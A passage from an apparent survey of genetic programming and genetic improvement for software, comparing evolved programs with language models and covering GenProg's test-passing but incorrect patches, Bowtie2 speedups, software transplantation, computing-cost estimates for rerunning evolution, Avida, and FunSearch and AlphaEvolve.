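Two earlier studies compared GP with GitHub Copilot, using published results for GP. In *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) gave Copilot each task's description and checked its first suggestion and up to ten alternatives. In *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis*, Sobania, Petke and colleagues (2024) collected 100 suggestions per task in June 2023.

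| Study | Copilot on PSB1 | GP on PSB1 | Copilot on PSB2 | GP on PSB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study (2021) | 24 of 29 | 25 of 29 | 15 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Second study (2024) | 26 of 29 | 25 of 29 | 20 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

Copilot's gain on PSB2 may come partly from having more attempts. The second study also reports success rates, which again show a clearer difference between the systems than the totals do. Copilot did significantly better than GP on 28 of the 54 tasks and significantly worse on three. On one of those three, printing a text with a given number of words per line, PushGP succeeded 91 times and Copilot once.

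The second study also casts doubt on PushGP's advantage on the five tasks that only it solved in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment. Copilot, an older system, had solved three of them, and it found every position of one text in another in 82 of 100 attempts. It also succeeded 67 and 79 times on the last two tasks in the table above, which neither PushGP nor GPT-4o solved. GPT-4o's zeros on these tasks are therefore probably due more to the prompts or the stricter checking than to the limits of what language models can write. PushGP solved only two tasks that neither language model did, the bouncing ball and the dice game, and it succeeded three times in 100 on each.

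Some of the language models' failures also come from the task descriptions. Sobania and colleagues found that many PSB2 descriptions were too vague even for a human programmer. Copilot wrote a working program for evaluating true-or-false expressions only after they explained what each symbol meant. Missing details may also explain why GPT-4o never succeeded at scoring Mastermind guesses from the description alone but succeeded 80 times when it also had examples.

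A more serious objection is that the models may have memorised the answers, since most of these tasks are available online. When the researchers typed only "Given a number of cents", Copilot completed the description of a coin problem and wrote a function for it. They then changed several steps in a task that involved calculating a checksum, a character derived from the other characters in a text, and gave Copilot the altered version. Copilot made every change correctly, so it was not simply repeating a stored answer. But Sobania and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a language model did notably worse on programming problems published after its training.

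GP programs are also harder for people to use. In the second study, a typical FizzBuzz program from a GP system that writes Python had about 30 lines, compared with about nine from Copilot. All 100 GP programs for the task had different structures, while Copilot's suggestions had only 13 different structures. Sobania and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because GP may find new ways to solve a problem. But much of the variety could also be useless code, which they found a lot of. A GP run can also take days, while Copilot answers in seconds.

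GPT-4o, released in 2024, is several generations old, so Hernandez and colleagues' results understate what language models can do in late 2026. Their tasks are also tiny by current standards. The benchmark in *SpecFirst*, for example, requires an AI system to rebuild entire programs such as the database SQLite. GP that starts from random programs has little chance at that scale, since PushGP never managed to reverse the long words in a line of text.

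## Evolving software that already exists

GP can start from software that people have already written instead of from random programs. Genetic improvement uses evolutionary search to repair, speed up or extend existing software. The search only has to find a small change to a program that mostly works, and the program's existing tests can score the attempts.

### Why working code is a better starting point

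Most faulty programs are almost right. A tutorial from the research website Genetic Improvement of Software (2020) gives the example of a programmer who types < instead of <=, a fault that takes one keystroke to correct. GP starting from scratch would have to write the rest of the program as well.

The code for a change often exists already, because programmers write similar lines over and over. In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, Gabel and Su (2010) asked how much of a new project a programmer could finish with a broken keyboard that can only copy and paste. They collected about 6,000 open-source projects with 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java, and looked for fragments of each project elsewhere in the collection. They measured the length of fragments in tokens, which are the words and symbols of a programming language ("x = x + 1;" has six).

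The table shows the percentage of a typical project that the programmer could paste together. The first figure counts only exact copies. The figure in brackets also counts fragments that match after consistent renaming of variables and functions.

| Length of fragment | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about 1 line) | 63.3 (98.3) | 54.5 (97.9) | 69.5 (98.2) |
| 20 tokens (about 3 lines) | 7.8 (59.5) | 3.2 (48.1) | 9.6 (72.2) |
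| 35 tokens (about 5 lines) | 4.1 (14.8) | 0.9 (9.8) | 3.9 (23.0) |
| 77 tokens (about 11 lines) | 2.0 (4.5) | 0.1 (1.6) | 1.8 (4.9) |

Ignoring names, almost any single line of code has been written before, but a passage of eleven lines is almost always new. Gabel and Su used the word "singularity" for a future point when people have already written all the software they need. They called the idea "somewhat absurd" if taken literally, since new needs keep appearing. But they thought GP could search far fewer programs if it kept to code that looks like what people write.

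The lines needed for a change are often already in the program. In *The Plastic Surgery Hypothesis*, Barr, Brun and colleagues (2014) examined 15,723 changes that programmers had made to Java projects. On average, 43% of a change matched lines already present in the version being changed, and 11% of the changes consisted entirely of such lines. But they started from the finished change and looked for its pieces, while a repair tool has to work out which of many thousands of lines to copy and where to put them.

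### How GenProg repairs a program

GenProg, the system that once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, relies on this kind of copying. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe a version for large C programs. The user supplies the program, the tests it passes and at least one test that it fails because of the bug. GenProg then works as follows:

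1. Find suspect statements. A statement that runs only in failing tests gets a weight of 1, and one that also runs in passing tests gets 0.1. Statements that no test runs get 0.
2. Create 40 patches, each with one random edit at a suspect statement. The edit deletes the statement, inserts a copy of another statement before it, or replaces it with a copy. All copies come from the same program. (An earlier version could also swap two statements, but swaps succeeded much less often.)
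3. Apply each patch, compile the program, and run the failing tests and a random tenth of the others. The originally failing tests count double in the score.
4. Select parents by tournament, mix the edits of each pair, and add another random edit to every patch. Return to step 3.
5. Stop when a patch passes every test, or after 10 generations or 12 hours.
6. Shrink the successful patch by removing edits that it does not need to pass the tests.

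GenProg stores only the edits, since 40 complete copies of a large program would not fit in memory. It copies a statement to a new location only if the variables the statement uses exist there. This restriction cut the share of patched programs that failed to compile from 32% to less than 10%.

Le Goues and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 defects in eight programs, including PHP, Python and the network tool Wireshark. The programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. The researchers reported repairs for 55 defects, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time, including failed attempts. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average. The work won a bronze award at the 2012 Humies, according to SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair*.

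Le Goues and colleagues compared two of GenProg's repairs with human ones. One concerned how Python reads the year "70". The human programmers had removed 17 lines of special processing and a table they used. GenProg removed the same 17 lines but left the unused table, which wastes a little memory but is otherwise harmless. Le Goues and colleagues had not inspected all of GenProg's patches by hand, and they warned that developers would need to check them.

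### What the accepted patches did

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied GenProg's 414 reported patches, reran the tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. In 304 cases, the patched program gave a wrong output on at least one of the tests that GenProg had used to accept the patch.

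| Result | Defects, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| GenProg reported a repair | 55 |
| At least one patch gave the correct output on every test | 18 |
| At least one patch was correct | 2 |

The first drop came from errors in the testing. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error, so a patch could ruin the image and still pass. PHP's test script was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a patch that crashed PHP could also crash the test script. GenProg counted some of these crashes as passes.

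The second drop came from gaps in the tests. Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 had the same effect as deleting a piece of the program or making it stop early. Often, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. In libtiff, for example, a safety check against oversized numbers contained a mistake. The patches deleted the whole check, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code.

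Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the corrected tests for 27 defects and correct patches for three. Those three defects included both that GenProg had repaired correctly, so neither needed copied code to fix.

GenProg's search also favours deletion. Suppose a bug has 100 suspect statements and GenProg could copy any of 1,000 others. That makes 100 possible deletions but 100,000 possible insertions. GenProg chooses deletion a third of the time, so in a few thousand attempts it will probably try almost every deletion but only about 1% of the insertions.

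Better tests did not rescue the method. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added a test for each of these defects, it produced none. They suggest two reasons:

- The right edit was usually out of reach. Another repair system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only three of those.
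- The score gave the search little guidance. Most defects had only one failing test, so the unpatched program was already one test short of a perfect score and nothing in between marked progress. RSRepair, a version that searches at random, reportedly found patches in fewer attempts than GenProg.

The benchmark was also harder than it sounds, because 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software should do. For those, a tool would have had to work out a new feature from the tests alone.

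The tests had been good enough for programmers, who would not normally delete a feature to make one test pass, but GenProg relied only on the tests. Prophet, a repair system that learned what good patches tend to look like from a large collection of past human fixes, produced correct patches for 14 of the same 105 defects.

### Making programs faster

Speeding up software avoids much of this difficulty, because researchers can compare the new version's outputs with the original's on as many inputs as they like. When the goal is speed, removing code may also be what the user wants.

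Bowtie2 is a widely used program that matches short pieces of DNA to their places in the human genome. In *Improving Source Code with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Harman (2014) report making the program 70 times faster by evolving changes to its 50,000 lines of C++. The best version differed from the original in seven lines. It also found very slightly better matches on DNA that the search had not used.

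The 70-fold gain applies to one kind of data, 36-letter sequences from one laboratory's scanner, which nobody had tuned the original program to handle. Langdon (2015), in *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing*, tried the same evolved version on public benchmarks with sequences of 100 to 400 letters. It was 27% faster than the original on average, but it found about 2% fewer correct matches among the longest sequences.

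Bowtie2's developers had meanwhile made more than 700 changes of their own. These included three of the seven evolved changes, apparently by coincidence, which suggests that the search had found improvements a skilled programmer would accept. Langdon added the other four to the developers' 2014 release, which made it 23% to 46% faster on the benchmarks. The original search had taken about one day of processor time.

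BarraCUDA does a similar job on graphics cards. In *Improving CUDA DNA Analysis Software with Genetic Programming*, Langdon, Lam and colleagues (2015) made one critical part of the program more than 100 times faster. The whole program became up to three times faster on short sequences and about 10% faster on longer ones. The overall gain was smaller because speeding up one part doesn't reduce the time spent elsewhere. If a part takes two thirds of the running time, making it instantaneous only triples the program's speed.

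BarraCUDA's developers released the evolved code in March 2015, and users were still downloading it regularly more than a year later. But the search had produced separate code for two graphics cards, and people merged the two versions by hand because a single version is easier to maintain. They have maintained it in the usual way since.

### Moving code between programs

Evolution can also add a feature by copying it from another program. *Software Product Line Engineering via Software Transplantation* (2023) traces the idea to a 2013 proposal by Mark Harman and colleagues. Barr, Harman and colleagues built a tool for this called µScalpel, which they describe in *Automated Software Transplantation* (2015).

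A programmer marks where the feature begins in the donor program and where it should go in the host, and supplies tests for the feature and for the host. µScalpel first collects every function that the feature might call, along with the code that prepares its data, which is far more than the feature needs. Genetic programming then removes statements and tries different ways of connecting the feature's variables to the host's, keeping versions that do better on the tests.

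Barr and colleagues tried to move features from five donor programs into three hosts. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the feature worked in its new program and the host still passed its old tests. In a larger trial, their tool µScalpel moved a video encoder from the program x264 into the media player VLC in 26 hours. It left out 47% of x264's code, which VLC did not need.

The comparison with human work is less clear. VLC's developers took 20 days on average to update their copy of x264, but those were calendar days, and they may have worked on it for only a few hours. The researchers also knew that the two programs could work together, because VLC already supported x264 and they had to remove that support before the experiment. The programmer still had to find the feature and choose where to put it, which Barr and colleagues describe as hard problems.

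A later tool, ProdScalpel, moves several features at once to build families of related programs. ProdScalpel's *About the Project* reports that the tool moved features 4.8 times faster on average than current practice.

### Evolving Java programs

GenProg and µScalpel edit source code, which has many rules that a random change can break. In *Flight of the FINCH through the Java Wilderness* (2011), Michael Orlov and Moshe Sipper instead evolve bytecode, the simpler instructions into which a compiler translates Java.

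FINCH starts with copies of one existing program and uses crossover to replace a section of one parent with a section of another. Before accepting the exchange, it checks that the new section takes the same types of values from the stack and leaves the same types behind, and that every variable has a value before the program reads it. For example, an instruction that multiplies two numbers can be replaced by one that adds them, but not by one that needs a different type of object. If the sections don't fit, FINCH picks others, and in one experiment it typically needed about 20 attempts. Because of these checks, every child can run, and another tool can turn the result back into readable Java.

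| Task | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Match the formula x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 99% |
| Guide a simulated ant along a food trail, 500 programs | 2% |
| The same, 10,000 programs and twice as many generations | 35% |
| Tell two intertwined spirals apart | 10% |
| Add up a list of numbers | 77% to 100%, depending on the starting program |
| Correct a flawed tic-tac-toe player | 88% to 100%, depending on the flaw |

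The starting program could be very bad. For the formula task, Orlov and Sipper used the worst random program from one of Koza's experiments. But it had to contain every kind of instruction that a solution would need, because crossover only rearranges existing code. They added some code to make sure it did. The tic-tac-toe task is closest to ordinary maintenance, since the starting program already played the game and had a single flaw.

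FINCH can handle nearly anything that Java allows, which earlier systems could not. But these experiments provide little evidence of how well it works on large programs. All of them evolved small pieces of code for textbook problems, and none changed a large program like those GenProg worked on.

### Repair tools in industry

The best-known industrial tool to come out of this research is SapFix, which Facebook announced in 2018. According to *Automated software transplantation*, a summary for the UK's national assessment of research, the PhD student who led the work on µScalpel later used transplantation in SapFix.

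When an automatic test crashed one of Facebook's apps, SapFix could propose undoing the change that had caused the crash or apply a template taken from earlier human fixes. If no template fitted, it tried small random mutations of the faulty code. It then tested the candidates and sent one to an engineer, who decided whether to use it. This review guarded against patches that passed the tests by removing a feature.

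By 2025–26, language models had taken over most of this work. In the simplest arrangement, an agent built on a language model reads the bug report, searches the code, writes a patch, runs the tests and revises the patch if they fail. This replaces evolution, since there is no population or crossover. Other systems keep the evolutionary loop but use a language model to write the mutations. AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved parts of Google's software this way.

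A language model avoids two of GenProg's limitations. It can write statements that appear nowhere in the program, and it has learned from a vast number of human fixes, as Prophet did on a smaller scale. It can also read comments and documentation that explain what a feature is for. But the tests are no more complete than before, so a patch from a language model can still pass them and be wrong.

### Why repair does not lead to new systems

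In a 2017 talk, *GI++ == Focused Auto Programming?*, the software engineering researcher Robert Feldt concluded that genetic programming had "under delivered on practical Automated Programming". He thought genetic improvement came closer than related methods, but he listed deleting and remixing existing code, and adjusting only the numbers in a fixed program, among the field's "cop outs". These tasks are easier because they have a clear goal and a small space to search.

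He also pointed out that programs with similar purposes need not have similar code. Suppose a program reads a researcher's citation count from Google Scholar, and its owner wants the same information from another website. The second site stores the number in a different format, so the new program may share few useful lines with the old one, and copying and rearranging the old code would not help much.

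The successes in this area depended on people to supply information that the search lacked. The original Bowtie2's output served as the correct answers for its replacement, and a programmer told µScalpel which feature to move and where. Genetic improvement is therefore a plausible tool for maintaining software a few lines at a time, provided that people write the tests and review the result. A new system has no earlier version or existing tests to guide the search.

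## Whether more computing power would be enough

Some leading GP researchers expected faster computers to take the method from small tasks to serious software. Their case starts from biology:

1. Natural selection produced human programmers, and nobody designed them.
2. Computers can run the same process of random change and selection.
3. Computers keep getting faster.
4. Evolved software will therefore come to match what people write.

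The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Natural selection may have produced programmers only through extraordinary luck, and computers may keep getting faster without ever being fast enough. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines both problems for a similar argument about evolving human-level AI.

### Forecasts based on faster hardware

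Koza writes that GP's results were "broadly correlated to increased availability of computing power". He compares the five computer systems that his group used between 1987 and 2002:

| Computer | Period | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64-node transputer machine | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec machine | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
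| 70-node Alpha machine | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II machine | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The results also became more impressive. The first computer solved only toy problems, the Parsytec machine matched inventions patented in the 20th century, and the Pentium machine matched some from the 21st. Koza expected this to continue. If computing power doubled every 18 months, in line with Moore's law, an 80-hour run would take 48 minutes after ten years and about half a minute after twenty.

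The table can't show how much of the progress came from speed, because the group was also improving its methods during those 15 years. The results were also mostly designs, so they provide little evidence about ordinary software.

In 2010 Sipper and Orlov made a forecast about software itself, that evolved programming would be prevalent "in about fifty years' time". In 2012 Sipper described this change as a coming revolution in software engineering.

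If computing speed doubled every 18 months for fifty years, computers would become about ten billion times faster. That would hardly help a search that tried every program. Each extra operation multiplies the number of possible programs by about 30, so the faster computer could cover programs only about seven operations longer. Extra speed makes a large difference only if the programs' scores guide the search towards good programs and let it skip nearly all the others.

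In his slides *The Future of Genetic Programming*, Spector also looks forward to evolving large software systems, but he emphasizes better methods more than hardware. Besides Push and lexicase selection, he describes autoconstructive evolution, in which programs produce their own offspring, so the way they vary can evolve too. He hopes for important scientific discoveries and for digital life that keeps evolving new forms.

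Spector lists two risks, "technology that we don't understand" and "human competitive technology", without elaborating. One of his own examples, an evolved formula from a prize-winning algebra project, illustrates the first. It consists of 40 x's, y's and z's in nested brackets, with nothing to show a reader why it works. In *Lee Spector*, a later interview by Faggella, he also discusses why people today may find future forms of intelligence hard to understand. The second risk is awkward for the field because its annual prizes reward human-competitive results.

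### Yampolskiy's challenge

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reviewed the field in 2018 and concluded that nobody had evolved nontrivial software from scratch. He counts software as nontrivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. He allows the search to use existing code libraries, but not an earlier version of the program or human help. He examined surveys and the best-known human-competitive results, judged that all the results were optimisations of some kind, and challenged other researchers to prove him wrong.

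The standard is rough, since one programmer may need an hour for a task that another finishes in ten minutes. But it is low for a method that was meant to replace programmers, and even the PSB2 tasks are probably too easy to meet it.

Yampolskiy considers ten explanations:

| Possible explanation | His answer |
|---|---|
| Researchers have programmed the method badly | Thousands of them are unlikely to have all got it wrong |
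| The method doesn't represent evolution properly | Then the theory is too vague to test |
| Fitness functions are inadequate | Human programmers face the same difficulty |
| Some programs never stop | Time limits deal with this |
| Nothing proves that an evolved program is correct | Most human software has no proof either |
| Programs satisfy the tests but not the purpose | So does some human software |
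| Simulated environments are too simple | The internet and virtual worlds are complex enough |
| Computers are too slow | Very likely |
| Software isn't suited to evolution | Possible, but it would also undermine the theory of evolution |
| The theory of evolution is wrong or incomplete | An extraordinary claim, to consider only after ruling out the rest |

He favours the explanation that computers are too slow, and compares GP with neural networks, which took decades of research to work well. But in the account he quotes, their eventual success had four causes: more computing power, more data, better software engineering and a few new algorithms.

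His conclusion also gives a different explanation, which is that working programs are scattered through a very large space, and evolution fails when small changes don't lead gradually to better scores. If that is the main obstacle, faster computers may help very little, whereas they will eventually solve the problem if slow computers are the only cause.

Yampolskiy's own example of a weak result shows how much depends on the fitness scores. The system took 5,700 generations to print "hi" and 6,057,200, about 1,000 times as many, to print "I love all humans", which is 15 characters longer. Yampolskiy suggests "Brute Forcing Strings" as a fair title for the work, but with 27 possible characters, trying every text would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ times as many attempts for the longer text. The search did far better because in both cases the fitness function contained the text and gave credit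 for each correct letter.

In his answer on fitness functions, Yampolskiy also ignores what programmers know about a program's purpose. He goes too far when he says the same obstacle prevents evolution from producing new engineering designs, since Koza's group had received a patent for evolved controllers 13 years earlier.

The paper is weakest where it treats evolved software as a test of biology. Yampolskiy imagines what Darwin would have predicted if he had known about computers, for example that simulated evolution would produce things as complex as those in nature. He counts the lack of such results against Darwin's theory. But GP usually works towards a fixed goal with a few thousand programs, and on Yampolskiy's own figures no computer has come close to the scale of natural evolution. The failure of such a small and different process is almost no evidence about the origin of species.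 In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter added that Yampolskiy ignores how biology limits the possibilities evolution has to search.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

For the amount of computation required, Yampolskiy relies largely on Shulman and Bostrom. They ask what it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems within one year. They count neurons because testing each creature's brain would probably be the most expensive part:

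1. **Neurons.** About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴. Allowing for all other animals raises the total to 10²⁵.
2. **Time.** Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life.
3. **Detail.** Simulating one neuron at normal speed takes between about 1 and 10¹⁰ operations per second, depending on how realistic the model is.

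Multiplying these gives 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so their low figure is about a thousand times smaller than the one calculated from their inputs.

At the low figure of 10³¹ operations per second, the rerun would take about 3 × 10³⁸ operations over a year, which has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds. That is about 3 × 10¹² times as many as a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is large for a language model in 2026. The gap is about 12 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. It grows to 15 if the rerun needs 10³⁴ operations per second, and to 25 at the top of the range.

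When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the world's fastest supercomputer performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would add 15 orders of magnitude, just enough to reach the bottom of their range.

The figure covers only nervous systems. Simulating bodies and a realistic world, which natural evolution didn't have to do, would add to it. Testing evolved brains in real robots would avoid simulating the world, but Shulman and Bostrom think the tests might take millions of years.

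However, this is the computation needed to evolve animals, one species of which learned to program. Evolving a payroll system might take far less, because the system doesn't need eyes, muscles or a brain. Yampolskiy doesn't explain why a program that takes an hour to write should need nearly as much.

The biological argument has a similar weakness. Natural selection produced brains that can learn to program, but it has not produced software directly. Its success is therefore better evidence that evolution can produce intelligence than that it can produce software.

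### The observation selection effect

Even a computer that could repeat the whole of evolution might not produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, all intelligent observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so the evidence looks favourable. This is called an observation selection effect. If intelligence is as rare as in the second case, the computer would have to simulate a vast number of planets before one produced it.

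In a set of slides, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats use to find insects. The existence of sonar on Earth suggests that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, people would not expect to find it here. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because nobody could have observed an Earth without it.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and puts one person in each of 10 numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. A person finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. There are two main views of what she should conclude:

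- **Self-sampling.** She should reason as if she were a random pick from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely.
- **Self-indication.** She should also take her existence as evidence that there are many people. Tails creates 100 times as many, which exactly cancels the first effect, so heads and tails are equally likely.

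On the self-indication view, people should strongly favour the idea that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. On the self-sampling view, the fact that humans exist does not show anything about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so other evidence is needed.

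Other animals provide evidence that some cognitive abilities are not extremely hard to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from humans. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive abilities on their own branches of the evolutionary tree. These cases count as evidence because human observers could exist even if no other animals had evolved such abilities.

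The evidence from intelligent animals such as octopuses and crows does not cover the whole path to human intelligence. These animals all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and the evolution of nervous systems might have been a stroke of luck. The step from these animals to humans may also be much harder than the earlier ones. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve if the self-sampling assumption is right, though the animal evidence rules out many of the ways it could be hard.

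### Tierra and Avida

Natural evolution keeps producing new kinds of organisms without a target, which researchers call open-ended evolution. If evolution on a computer could do the same, running it longer might eventually produce complex software. Bill O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003) describes two systems built to study evolution without a target.

The first was Tierra, by the ecologist Tom Ray. Its "organisms" are programs that compete with one another and copy themselves with occasional mutations. Those that copy themselves most successfully become common, without a fitness function to choose parents.

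Chris Adami of the California Institute of Technology built Avida on the same idea in the 1990s, but he rewarded organisms that computed logic functions with extra processor time, which let them reproduce faster. Adami and the biologist Richard Lenski used Avida to study how complex features arise. The first organisms could only copy themselves, but some of their descendants could compute many logic functions, and the researchers could trace every step in between. Some mutations that were harmful when they appeared turned out to be essential for later abilities. Lenski stresses that complex features evolved only when the environment also rewarded some of the simpler ones leading to them.

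Microsoft took an interest in this work. It expected programs to become so large within 20 to 50 years that their errors would make them unusable, and it wanted to know whether designers could evolve programs instead of writing them. Adami's team spent a year studying which features make a programming language suitable for evolution. Microsoft then turned to more applied research, and the team went back to basic questions.

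Bryson and Ofria (2013) later studied the language question systematically in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*. Avida's standard language has 26 instructions, which work on three memory cells and two stacks. Bryson and Ofria made a series of changes to it, keeping the useful ones as they went. They tested each version in seven environments that rewarded different abilities, with 200 separate populations in each.

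Every population started from one organism that could only copy itself, on a grid with room for 3,600 organisms. Mutations could replace, insert or delete instructions whenever an organism divided. Each run lasted 100,000 time steps, and living organisms executed an average of 30 instructions per step. The runs averaged 12,423 generations.

Two changes brought substantial improvements in most environments. One let an instruction specify all the memory cells it used, so that "add" could take its two numbers from any cells and put the result in any other. The other provided separate instructions for sending out a number and reading a new one, which a single instruction had previously done together. Some versions of the other changes, such as more memory cells and new kinds of jumps, helped significantly in several environments. Some did harm, and most had no consistent effect.

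A better language can therefore achieve more in the same number of time steps. But the experiment doesn't show that digital evolution can keep producing novelty, because the environments mostly posed fixed problems that the researchers had chosen. Bryson and Ofria write that evolutionary algorithms tend to produce solutions of limited complexity.

Scale explains part of the difference from nature. A full population in this experiment executed about 10¹⁰ instructions, some 28 orders of magnitude fewer than the lowest estimate for rerunning the evolution of nervous systems. A shortage of generations explains the difference less convincingly. Bill O'Neill quotes Lenski as saying that his laboratory bacteria were still changing in major ways after more than 30,000 generations in a constant environment. That is less than three times the average length of an Avida run, although the bacteria lived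 in far larger populations and had a far richer chemistry.

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary ecologist, thought Avida left out the ecology that drives natural evolution. Organisms in nature change one another's surroundings, which keeps creating new problems. Everything in Avida, however, had lived in the same simple world for almost a decade. Adami replied that his team was adding separate habitats and resources. More habitats would allow more variety, but they would not make the resulting programs useful as software unless the rewards matched what people wanted.

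### Savings from a cleverer search

Engineers could avoid much of the work that natural evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of that work, including the contest between parasites and immune systems, had nothing to do with intelligence. A larger brain can also be a disadvantage, because it uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Engineers could select for intelligence directly with a series of gradually harder tests, which might take far fewer operations than simulating every brain for a whole lifetime.

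Natural evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it can't use the result of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one. A search that could make such predictions would waste fewer attempts.

Shulman and Bostrom cannot say how much computation all this would save, but suggest it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting their low total of 3 × 10³⁸ operations by 5 orders of magnitude would leave the rerun far out of reach. Cutting it by 10 would reduce it to about 300 training runs of 10²⁶ operations, and cutting it by 25 would make it trivial. The uncertainty about how much better methods would save is therefore as large as the gap that faster hardware would otherwise have to close.

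Yampolskiy thought that people would first have to build a machine with general intelligence, which could then supply the missing knowledge by judging the programs that GP produced. But a search can also use knowledge before it scores any programs, by making changes that are more likely to work.

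## Evolution with language models proposing the changes

Language models can make such changes. In language-model-driven evolution, a model replaces crossover and mutation, and an automatic procedure called the evaluator runs and scores each new program. As in GP, programs with good scores are more likely to become the starting point for further changes.

### Why a trained model makes better changes

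To restore the missing final division in the list-averaging program, random mutation has to hit on the right place, operator and two values, and most of its attempts will damage something else. A language model reads the whole program before changing it. The function's name, "average", and a variable called "total" indicate the code's purpose, and in most of the programs the model has learned from, a division by the length follows such a loop. The model also usually writes valid code and refers to variables that exist, so it wastes fewer attempts.

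Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, mutated programs with a model trained on code changes from GitHub. Programmers add a short message describing each change they save there. The model learned to predict which lines a programmer had removed and added, given the file and the message. The researchers then gave it a program to mutate and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function".

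They compared this model with random mutation on a one-line program that tells whether an odd number of its four input bits are 1. They introduced up to five faults, first by misnaming the variables one at a time and then by changing the final 2 to a 3. The correct line and one with all five faults might look like this:

```
return (b1 + b2 + b3 + b4) % 2
return (c1 + c2 + c3 + c4) % 3
```

Each mutation had to repair every fault in a single step. If a random edit had a 1 in 20 chance of correcting each fault, it would correct all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. In the experiment, none of 100,000 random mutations corrected all five. The language model could, and its success rate fell only with the fifth fault, which was of a different kind. The test suited the model, because the faults are obvious to anyone who reads the line. But it shows that a model can make several changes that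 only work together, which random mutation almost never does.

### From simulated robots to FunSearch

In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots for a simulator called Sodarace. The model had seen no such programs in training. The search started from one mediocre design written by a person and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. The researchers then used these programs to train another model to design robots for a given terrain. They still expected ordinary GP to do better on programs very different from those in a model's training data.

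A language model can propose changes to programs without being specially trained on changes. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) describes giving a general code model several parent programs and treating whatever it writes next as their child. When the programs described robots, about 30% of the children written by a six-billion-parameter model were valid.

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. One was the cap set problem. The aim is to choose as many points as possible, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, so that no three form a line. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the maximum is four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and nobody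 knew the maximum.

FunSearch did not ask the model for the points. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, explain the arrangement, which has three parts:

- A priority function gives every point a number. This is the only part that evolves.
- A fixed program goes through the points from the highest number to the lowest and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line.
- The evaluator checks the result and returns the number of points as the score.

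In two dimensions, a function that ranks points without a 2 highest finds the four points above. This method is useful because a few lines of code can describe a large, regular set. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, use a simple prompt for this kind of search. The prompt contains two earlier functions, numbered 0 and 1, followed by the first line of function 2 and a comment calling it an improved version of function 1. The model writes the rest. It may mix the two functions, alter one of them or produce something new, so the same prompt can act as crossover or mutation.

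### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips |
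| Programs requested from the model | Millions | Thousands |
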